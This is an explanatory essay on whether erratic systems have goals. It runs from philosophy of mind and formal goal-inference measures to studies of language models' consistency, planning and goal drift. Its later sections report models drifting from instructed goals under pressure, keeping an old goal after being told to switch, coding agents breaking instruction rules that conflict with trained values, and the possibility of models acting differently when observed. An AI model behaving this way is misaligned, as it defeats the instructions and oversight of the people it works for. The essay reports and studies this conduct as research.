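Representationalists hold that a goal is an inner state that stands for an outcome and helps to cause behaviour. Jerry Fodor took beliefs and desires to be structures in the brain, something like sentences in a language of thought. Dennett compares Fodor's picture to the way he made his own frames of dots, where an orderly process produces a pattern and noise then obscures it. Even the frame that looks random came from a program with an instruction to print ten black dots and then ten white.

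Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), also explained how inner states get this role. When a rat learns to press a lever at the sound of a tone, an inner state comes to control the movement because it indicates the tone. The rat's hunger helps explain the learning, because it makes food a reward. On either theory, disordered behaviour can have an orderly cause, so the woman with the faulty nerves can still want to leave, and step 5 is false as a general claim.

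Dennett replies that a system can produce an orderly pattern without containing a copy of it. He made a second set of frames by scattering black dots most thickly around the middle of each bar. The program then repeatedly chose three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared, though no instruction specified where the edges should be. Similarly, "she wants a promotion" might accurately summarise what thousands of brain processes do together, even if none of them represents a promotion.

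Dennett doesn't deny that there are inner representations. In *True Believers* he expects some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct. But he thinks an inner feature counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that we can interpret. Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes a more radical position from Dennett's sketch of interpretationism, that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, though we can't in practice do without talking about them. A defender of step 5 can't use that position, because it denies goals to everybody.

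### Two goals that fit the same past

A goal that explains everything a system has done may still give bad predictions in a new situation. Suppose a robot has delivered a thousand parcels to the blue door at the north end of a building. "It is trying to reach the blue door" and "it is trying to reach the north end" both fit those deliveries perfectly, so a formal score of fit would be the same for each. If the owner paints the south door blue and the north door green, the two goals give conflicting predictions. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* warns that the intentional stance can fail when circumstances change in certain ways, much as knowing a computer's design doesn't help predict its behavior once it is submerged in liquid helium.

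This is less of a problem with people, because we already know roughly what they want. Dennett's instruction to attribute the desires a system ought to have relies on a familiar list that includes survival, food and comfort. We have no such list for a large neural network. One can therefore object that the intentional stance works only if we already have a good idea of the system's goals, which is what we were trying to find out.

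Dennett would answer that varied behaviour leaves less room for rival interpretations. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who observed that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decodings will both make sense. But extra behaviour helps only where the rival interpretations lead to different predictions. Another thousand deliveries to the same door would not separate "blue" from "north", though one delivery after the repainting might. If the robot then goes to the wrong door, the observer has learned that it was pursuing a different goal from the one expected, and has no reason to conclude that it had no goal.

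### Checking inner evidence against behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that researchers can't find a language model's goals by looking only inside the model and ignoring its behaviour, even though they can examine every number in it. The usual method is to list the characteristics of a mental state and then search the model for an internal state that has them. For belief, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity as it processes sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", each labelled "true" or "false". If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the model seems to represent truth.

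One such probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later probes did better, but Friedman and Duede point out that even a successful probe may be detecting something close to truth, such as what experts widely believe. It may also be detecting what Bratman calls acceptance, which means taking something as settled for practical purposes. A cook may accept that all twelve guests are coming, and buy food for twelve, while believing that two of them will cancel. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief is supposed to change only with the evidence. So to find out which attitude she has, one has to see what she does in different circumstances, such as whether she still plans for twelve when the food is very expensive.

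Friedman and Duede find the same difficulty with intention. Williams examined evidence about a model writing a rhyming couplet. The model had apparently settled on "hat" as its last word, but an alternative, "cat", continued to influence the line. Williams took this as evidence against calling the state an intention, since an intention should settle what to do. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind, and often carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B open. The internal state looks much the same whether the model is keeping "cat" as a fallback or never committed to "hat". They recommend studying models across many prompts, tools and conversation histories.

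They take neuroscience as their model. Biologists had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that those signals mostly came from other fish, and that prey produced much narrower ones. They then tested narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism that nobody had known to look for.

This is a good argument that researchers need behaviour to identify an inner state. It doesn't show that the goal consists in the behaviour, and Friedman and Duede don't say that it does. They expect research on the internal workings of models to produce important results, and they acknowledge that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. The behaviour also doesn't have to be orderly when researchers look inside. If doctors had recorded the brain activity of the woman with the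 faulty nerves while she could still walk to doors, they could recognise the same activity later. They would have good reason to believe that she was trying to leave, even though her limbs were moving at random.

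## How to infer a goal from noisy behaviour

The movements of the woman with the faulty nerves were completely random, so observers could not infer a goal from them. Most erratic behaviour is only partly random, and an observer can often infer its goal. The usual method is to specify how often an agent with each possible goal would take each action, including by mistake, and then find the goal that makes the observed actions most likely.

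### An agent that makes mistakes

The standard model of a noisy agent is

P(action | goal) ∝ e^(β × value)

The left side is the probability of an action given a goal, ∝ means "is proportional to", and the value of an action is how well it serves the goal. β sets how closely the agent's choices follow those values. At β = 0, every action is equally likely and the goal makes no difference. As β rises, the agent chooses the best action more often, and at infinity it always chooses a best action. If β is negative, the agent favours bad actions.

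Suppose a driver wants to get home quickly and can take routes of 20, 21 or 30 minutes. If each extra minute lowers a route's value by 1 and β is 1, she takes the 20-minute route 73 percent of the time, the 21-minute route 27 percent, and the 30-minute route about once in 30,000 trips. If β is 0.1, the figures are 44, 40 and 16 percent. In this model, large mistakes are rarer than small ones, which is roughly how people behave when paying attention.

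Now take a drunk man on a long straight road, with a pub at one end (A) and his house at the other (B). He is heading for one of them, but only 70 percent of his steps go the right way. An observer who thinks the two destinations equally likely sees him take 14 steps towards A and 6 towards B. Each step towards A is 0.7/0.3 times as likely if he is going to A as if he is going to B, and each step towards B cancels one of these. The odds that he is going to A are therefore

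(0.7/0.3)¹⁴ × (0.3/0.7)⁶ = (0.7/0.3)⁸ ≈ 879 to 1

The observer is now almost certain where the man is going, but will still be wrong about his next step 30 percent of the time. Watching him longer would make the observer more certain of the destination, but no better at predicting the next step. Even an observer who started at 100 to 1 against the pub would now favour it by about 9 to 1.

We could still infer a much less reliable walker's goal, but it would take longer. If 51 percent of his steps went the right way, we would typically need to see about 8,500 steps to reach the same odds.

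The odds of 879 to 1 apply only if the man is going somewhere. He might instead be wandering, with each step equally likely to go either way. This exact sequence of steps has a probability of 0.7¹⁴ × 0.3⁶ if he is going to A and 0.5²⁰ if he is wandering, and the first is only about five times the second. So after 20 steps it is much clearer which goal he has, if he has one, than whether he has one. After 200 steps in the same proportions, the odds against wandering would be about 14 million to 1.

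### Scoring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from Dennett's intentional stance and turn the comparison with wandering into a score. For each candidate goal, they find the value of β at which the noisy-agent model best fits the behaviour, then measure how much better that model predicts the behaviour than a uniform guess, which gives every action the same probability. If the goal is unknown, they take the candidate with the highest score. They call this score maximum entropy goal-directedness because, for each level of success, the model assumes the most random behaviour that would achieve it.

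In their main example, cheese appears to the left or right of a mouse, which can tell where it is. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 percent of the time. The best-fitting model gives that choice a probability of 0.9, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse does is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325

A uniform guess gives each choice a probability of 1/2, whose logarithm is −ln 2 ≈ −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, ln 2 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). If the mouse went to the cheese half the time, the model could do no better than the uniform guess, so the score would be zero.

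If the agent succeeds at exactly its usual rate, multiplying the score by the number of choices gives the logarithm of the odds against pure chance.

| Choices that serve the goal | Score per choice (nats) | Odds against chance after 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 5 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 47 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.368 | about 1,570 to 1 |
| 100% | 0.693 | about 1,050,000 to 1 |

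A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.693. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because failing so consistently is not an accident either, though they mention that one could give its score a minus sign.

The score was tested in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a corner without the wind blowing it onto a cliff. The score fell gradually towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell as the target area grew, even though the agent still behaved optimally. Success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying, since many agents with other goals would also have succeeded.

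An agent can score zero and still have a goal. A perfect player of matching pennies shows heads half the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so no model can predict the player's choices better than a uniform guess. The player therefore scores zero for every possible goal, despite playing this way to avoid losing money.

The player's score goes from the minimum to the maximum if we describe the decision differently. Suppose the player has a machine with eleven settings, from 0 to 100 percent heads in steps of ten, and faces an opponent who will exploit any bias. The player chooses 50 percent every time. If we count the setting as the decision, the score is ln 11 ≈ 2.4 nats, the highest possible with eleven options.

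MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure depends heavily on which variables are chosen. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards performing its own actions, so they say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A system may also be pursuing something nobody thought to measure. They conclude that the score measures evidence, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. By their account, a low score wouldn't establish step 5 of the argument, that a chaotic system has no goals.

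### Agents and devices

A clock's behaviour is far from random, but its regularity comes from its mechanism, so ruling out chance is not enough to show that a system has a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore compare two kinds of explanation. A device follows rules about how to react, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent does whatever best serves some goal. Some systems fit both descriptions about equally well. A thermostat can be said to "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" or to "keep the temperature near the setting". The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is much simpler to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go than as a device, which would take an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

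The researchers moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and calculated whether it was more likely to be a device or an agent. A device reacted only to its own last move and to what was in front of it, which still allowed about 280 trillion sets of rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The calculation started with even odds and updated them by Bayes' rule as the triangle moved.

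| Path | More likely | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The most predictable path, which went round in circles, was the clearest case of a device. The inefficient route to a balloon was better evidence of a goal than the direct route, because the balloon on the inefficient route was hard to reach and a system without a goal would probably not have reached it.

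The odds for the path that changed direction come from a model in which an agent can switch goals, though switches become less likely over time. When Orseau and colleagues tried a model in which an agent keeps one goal throughout, the same path was about a trillion times more likely to come from a device than from an agent. An observer who assumes that goals never change will therefore mistake an agent that changes goals for a device. Step 2 of the argument requires a stable mind, so anyone who applies it risks the same mistake.

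The method chooses between two explanations even when both predict poorly. For the random path, it chose the device explanation, although both explanations predicted the path worse than a guess that gave each of the four directions a 25 percent chance.

### Changing what actions do

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe perfectly achieves the goal of stopping the water, if we describe it as having that goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues' method could count such a rock as an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. They propose testing whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock would fail this test because it would not adapt if somebody widened the pipe.

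In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 percent of the time and slips to the other side the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. If an experimenter then makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose 75 percent of the time, the chances for left and right swap, and left becomes the better choice. A mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn what has changed, while a clockwork mouse built to go right will keep going right.

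This test works even if the mouse is unpredictable. If it picks the better side only 70 percent of the time, it will go left on 30 percent of trials before the change and 70 percent after, and an experimenter can detect that difference over enough trials. The test also works for the player of matching pennies. Suppose a weak opponent, who shows heads 60 percent of the time, replaces the expert. A player who wins when the coins match and wants the money will soon show heads every time.

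The test is strict in another way. If an engineer rewires a heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts to changes in what actions do but the finished system generally doesn't.

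This may be a reasonable definition of an agent, but it is too strict a test for having a goal. An *E. coli* bacterium whose swimming machinery ran backwards might never correct for it, yet a normal one's behaviour is organised to reach food. A person could also fail the test just because nobody had told them of the change. Passing the test is therefore much more informative than failing it.

### Tom and the biscuits

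All these methods assume that an agent does better than chance at reaching its goal. The observer inferred that the drunk man wanted to go to the pub because most of his steps went towards it. But a man who wanted to go home and took 70 percent of his steps in the wrong direction would walk in exactly the same way. The odds of 879 to 1 therefore depended on the assumption that the man steps towards his goal more often than away from it. Likewise, in the noisy-agent model, reversing the sign of both β and the values leaves every probability unchanged, because (−β) × (−value) = β × value.

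*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It divides an agent into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the agent's skills and biases. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the goal is, so it can be paired with any goal.

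Suppose Tom eats a biscuit whenever he passes the tin, and an observer knows for certain that he always will.

| Reading | Value of eating | Value of walking past | How Tom chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes biscuits | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option |
| He doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit |
| He hates biscuits | −1 | 0 | Takes the worse option |
| He is trying to lose weight | −1 | 0 | Takes the better option, except near biscuits |

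All four readings predict that Tom will eat the biscuit. Offering him cakes or crisps wouldn't settle which reading is right, because each could include rules for those as well. More observation helps only if we already assume something about how Tom chooses. Arghal, Chen and colleagues note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent always acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and the experimenter can design its surroundings. They doubt that these assumptions hold for agents built on language models.

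Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest reading doesn't identify Tom's goal, because the first three readings are all about as simple as any reading can be. The last, which most people would consider if Tom kept complaining about his weight, is more complicated because it has to specify his weakness. A full account of a real person would have to specify a huge number of such biases, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

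They argue for this part of their case without proving it, and it is open to question. Physicists could likewise divide the history of the universe into starting conditions and laws of nature, then propose the "law" that whatever happened had to happen, but this doesn't stop them looking for laws. The sensible account of a person is complicated, but it may still be the shortest way to generate everything they do. The reading on which Tom hates biscuits is harder to dismiss this way, because it differs from the first reading only by two changes of sign, so the two are almost equally simple.

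In practice, people judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people rarely choose what they like least. With a few such assumptions, an observer might be able to infer the rest from behaviour. Evidence from inside Tom's head might also help, since the theorem covers only behaviour.

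None of this is a reason to deny goals to erratic systems in particular, because the theorem is about deterministic behaviour that the observer can already predict perfectly. Tom is perfectly predictable, and his goal is still in doubt.

### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first example is a mouse in a maze without cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. They admit that MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice a score of zero. That score means only that this maze provides no evidence, and a researcher can put the mice in another maze.

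The same behaviour can also fit several goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop feeling hungry. Similarly, the parcel robot's deliveries fitted both the blue door and the north end as goals.

Goals are also harder to infer when agents interact. Suppose two mice are after the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walked away may be bluffing, or may have a poor sense of smell. To work out the best move, each mouse has to model the other, which is modelling it in turn, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. A measure that compares behaviour with the best possible strategy then can't be used, because that strategy is unknown.

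Rajcic and Søgaard also don't think that looking inside a system avoids these problems, because systems with the same goal can work in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the classifier saw only the raw weights and not what the networks did with any input. Partly in response to this critique, Arghal and colleagues looked at a model's internal activity as the model moved around a grid, and could tell roughly where its goal was.

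Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead. They are open to the reply that the assumptions are just useful heuristics and the scores one more tool, as long as researchers state their assumptions clearly.

That reply seems about right. The question "does the mouse want cheese?" is vague, but many of the more precise questions behind it have answers. An experimenter can swap the piece of cheese for another, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it still runs. Some vagueness will remain, as it does with people. A man who asks for a coffee may have no view about whether he wants this cup or one just like it, but we still say he wants coffee. The objection applies equally to steady and erratic systems, so it can't justify extra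 doubt about the erratic ones.

### How much of a goal behaviour can reveal

Once an observer has a list of possible goals and a model of how the agent would pursue each, information theory can say how much there is to learn. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, do this for a person whom an AI system is assisting. They define goal revelation as the average amount by which watching what happens reduces an observer's uncertainty about the person's goal:

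revelation = H(goal) − H(goal | what happened)

H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about which of two destinations the drunk man is heading for. A single step removes about 0.12 bits on average, and after his 14 steps one way and 6 the other, about 0.013 bits remain.

The main result, published in November 2026, puts limits on revelation from both sides. The lower limit depends on how reliably the person reaches their goals. Suppose there are four equally likely goals, no two of which the person can reach together, and the person attains whichever one they pursue 90 percent of the time. An observer who guesses that the goal was whatever the person ended up with will be right at least 90 percent of the time. A standard theorem, Fano's inequality, then guarantees that what happened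 reveals at least

2 − 0.469 − 0.158 ≈ 1.37 bits

out of a possible 2. Here 0.469 is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and 0.158 covers which of the other three goals it was if the guess is wrong. The guarantee doesn't depend on the person's route, so outcome predictability is enough to reveal most of the goal however poor action predictability may be.

How much a person's actions can affect what happens sets the upper limit on what an observer can learn about their goal. Within that limit, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a goal stays hidden. The first is that different goals may lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two observable behaviours, watching can reveal at most one of the log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits needed to identify the goal. The second is that different behaviours may lead to the same results, because the world is noisy.

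In 50,000 simulated situations, an agent with one of five goals took the best of eight actions for its goal, and chance then partly determined the outcome. On average, an observer needed 2.32 bits of information to identify the goal, and the outcome provided 0.50. Of the missing information, 1.69 bits were lost to chance and 0.14 were lost because different goals called for the same action. The agents had definite goals and chose without randomness, but a single outcome still provided only about a fifth of the information needed to identify the goal.

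Behaviour can also reveal a goal without achieving it. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a control panel that usually works. If someone swaps the wires, pursuing either goal brings about the other. In the researchers' example, the person succeeds 90 percent of the time with the original wiring and never with the swapped wiring, but an observer who knows about the swap learns 0.9 bits about the goal from the outcome in both cases. An observer who didn't know about the swap would infer the wrong goal, as someone might with Tom if he really did hate biscuits.

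More observation can overcome noise if the agent keeps the same goal, but it can't distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour. In matching pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, but both show heads half the time if they play perfectly. An observer who sees only one player's coins can't tell which player it is, however many rounds they watch. To find out, they would have to bring in an opponent who favours heads and see whether the player starts showing more heads or more tails.

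## How steady the behaviour of language models is

Language models are easier to study than people in one respect. A researcher can ask a model the same question thirty times, and it will answer each time with no memory of its earlier answers. Researchers have used this to measure how much models' behaviour varies and to test whether anything steadier lies behind the variation.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

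The "hot mess" hypothesis, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, began with a small survey that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked these by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals would explain their behaviour. The entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

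Hägele and colleagues measured models' mistakes instead of relying on these opinions. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. These are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, tried to fix bugs in real software, and answered questions about their own attitudes, for instance to being disconnected. The models generally attempted each task at least 30 times.

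The analysis splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its results vary but are right on average.

In the software tasks, each automatic test of the model's code is scored 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the code passes one test in 27 of 30 attempts, so its average score is 0.9. Then bias² is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and error incoherence is 0.09/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.9. If the code passes in only 3 attempts, bias² is 0.81, variance is still 0.09, and error incoherence is 0.1. For a single test, error incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that gets better at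 the test also gets more "incoherent". The measure is more informative over many tests. A model that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth scores 0, while a model that fails each of the ten tests at random in a tenth of its attempts scores 0.9.

The clearest finding was that error incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. Questions that need long reasoning tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between answers A and B on almost every attempt.

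The effect of model size was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions but less consistent on the hardest questions, though that last trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill, and let each model take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point. But bias fell faster with size than variance did, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This is a problem for step 5 of the argument, that a chaotic system has no goals, because error incoherence rose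 as the models got better at reaching the target.

Averaging several answers makes a model steadier. The average of ten independent answers has a tenth of the variance and the same bias, and o4-mini's answers to science questions fit this pattern. An agent often can't do this because it can't undo an action and try again, so its errors build up unless something corrects them.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal".

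### A better model can have a worse score

High error incoherence does not show that a model has no goal. Take two models:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

If A and B were darts players and the distances were in metres, A's throws would cluster around a point 30 cm from the bull's-eye, with a spread of about 10 cm, and B's around a point 1 cm from it, with a spread of about 3 cm. B has by far the higher error incoherence, even though its total error is a hundredth of A's and anyone watching would say that B was aiming at the bull's-eye.

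The score describes only the errors a model still makes. A consistent wrong goal would bias the model's average answer away from the right one, so a high score is some evidence that the model has no such goal on that task. We would also expect a high score from a model that has the right goal but pursues it imperfectly.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong contributor RobertM makes a similar objection, arguing that the paper switches between its technical definition of "incoherence" and the ordinary meaning. By the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. RobertM adds that the smaller imitation optimisers missed the target because they lacked ability rather than because they had a different aim, so their bias is almost no evidence about misaligned goals. A commenter pointed out that the best strategy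 in some games is to randomise, so a perfect player of matching pennies would seem incoherent by the paper's measure if one scored the individual moves.

Another commenter defended the inference, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it and so would fail in the same way each time. If it kept picking a new goal at random, it would undo its own work on any long task. This seems right, but it shows only that scattered errors are evidence against a stable *wrong* goal.

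One of the paper's researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The measure doesn't cover how many mistakes a model makes, or whether its mistakes within one transcript fit together. The researchers changed the wording to "error-incoherence" and toned down the accompanying blog post, but stood by the main result. They replied that companies are trying to reduce total error, not to change its mix of bias and variance, so it is still worth asking what kind of error will be left. They would also rather face a model whose unintended behaviour varied between runs than one that kept pursuing the same unwanted outcome.

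In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the link with long tasks their most robust finding, but here too critics have suggested another explanation. A short argument may make only one answer look plausible, while a long calculation has several places to slip and can end at any of the four options. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whoever made them, and comparing attempts at the same question wouldn't remove the effect. If so, the finding would still help someone forecast a model's mistakes, but it would be due more to the questions than to the models.

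### A model in a maze

A model may also make a wrong move because it is confused about its surroundings, while still having its goal. Arghal and colleagues looked for such cases by studying behaviour and internal activity together. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to reach a goal square on a grid, one move at a time. The model received the whole grid as text. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from completely open to mazes.

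Every move was on a shortest route on open grids, compared with 67 percent of moves in mazes. Accuracy also fell from 97 percent on the smallest grids to 79 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the errors seem to have depended on the route's difficulty, not its direction.

The model could also pursue one goal for the sake of another. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. Three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key, so most of them had the same cause, though each might look random on its own. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the training text taught the model to associate keys with progress in games.

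The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe identified roughly 70 to 76 percent of squares correctly. The resulting maps were blurred and showed walls poorly, but on average they placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions.

On average, 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the blurred map had been accurate. In these cases, the model may have been trying to reach the goal with a mistaken idea of where things were. But in many positions two of the four moves are equally good, so a wrong move can fit a blurred map by luck. Over all moves, the real grid explained the model's behaviour slightly better than the reconstructed maps (87 percent against 82.5 percent). The result is therefore suggestive, and it shows how an observer who counts only wrong moves could underestimate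 how goal-directed a system is.

### Planning ahead

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity before it made the first. Before the model had written out any reasoning, the best probe got the next move right 41.5 percent of the time and all of the first five moves right 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would get 25 percent and 0.1 percent, but that is a low standard because many routes run straight for several squares. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy for the next move rose to 66.5 percent, but its accuracy for longer sequences fell. The model's internal activity seems to have encoded a rough route at first and then mainly the next move.

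These probes show that the model's activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The researchers altered that activity to match a grid with the goal or the starting square moved. Changing one layer of the network had no effect on the model's choices, and they had to change every layer at once to affect them.

Better evidence of this kind comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet. Before the model started the second line, it was already representing words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So the planned ending helped determine the words before it.

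The philosopher Iwan Williams objected to calling such a state an intention because "cat" went on influencing a line that the model had apparently decided to end with "hat". Friedman and Duede's comparison with a Plan B seems to answer that objection, but it leaves open whether the model would stick to its first choice if a slightly better rhyme became available, as Bratman's theory requires of an intention. Still, the plan only has to last for one line, and intentions can be brief. The intention to catch a falling glass lasts less than a second. "Rabbit" guided what the model wrote, so it is reasonable to call it a short-lived plan, even if it isn't an intention in Bratman's sense.

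### Keeping to a goal over a long task

Over longer periods, a model may gradually stop pursuing the goal in its instructions, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having language models manage a simulated investment portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The models then came under pressure from news articles and emails to pursue a conflicting goal, such as higher profits, but were never told to switch goals. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that a model puts into stocks that serve the instructed goal. If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2.

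Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and all of them drifted to some degree. When told simply that their goal was profit, the models had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93. With emissions as the goal, the scores were 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the models that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. With that instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

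Newer models drift less under this pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 rounds, while the older GPT-4o-mini did.

The newer models had more trouble when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its past decisions in their context. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every variation tested. In one variation, most models seemed to identify the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they didn't sell the wrong ones. Some of this may be misunderstanding, since GPT-5-mini did much better once it was told explicitly that the goal also applied to stocks it already held.

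In another test, the researchers changed the instructions after 15 rounds to give the models the opposite goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, and almost no runs mixed the two goals. Menon and colleagues count keeping the old goal as drift because the models didn't follow their current instructions. In Bratman's terms, it looks more like too much stability, as with the businessman Mark and his merger.

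Drift can also favour one direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested whether coding agents would keep to a rule in their instructions over a series of tasks. According to the summary in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), the agents abandoned rules that conflicted with values they held strongly, but resisted pressure in the opposite direction. The agents did not follow their instructions reliably, but an observer who knew which values their training had made strongest could predict which rules they would break.

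Some failures fit no such pattern. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it gets stuck in a "meltdown" and rarely recovers. The meltdowns show no clear connection with how full the model's context is, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them. During a meltdown, the model may really have stopped pursuing a profit. Step 5 could then be true of it during that time, even though the same model pursues a profit in other runs.

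GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so the drift tests probably understate how well the latest models keep to a goal.

### When the wording changes

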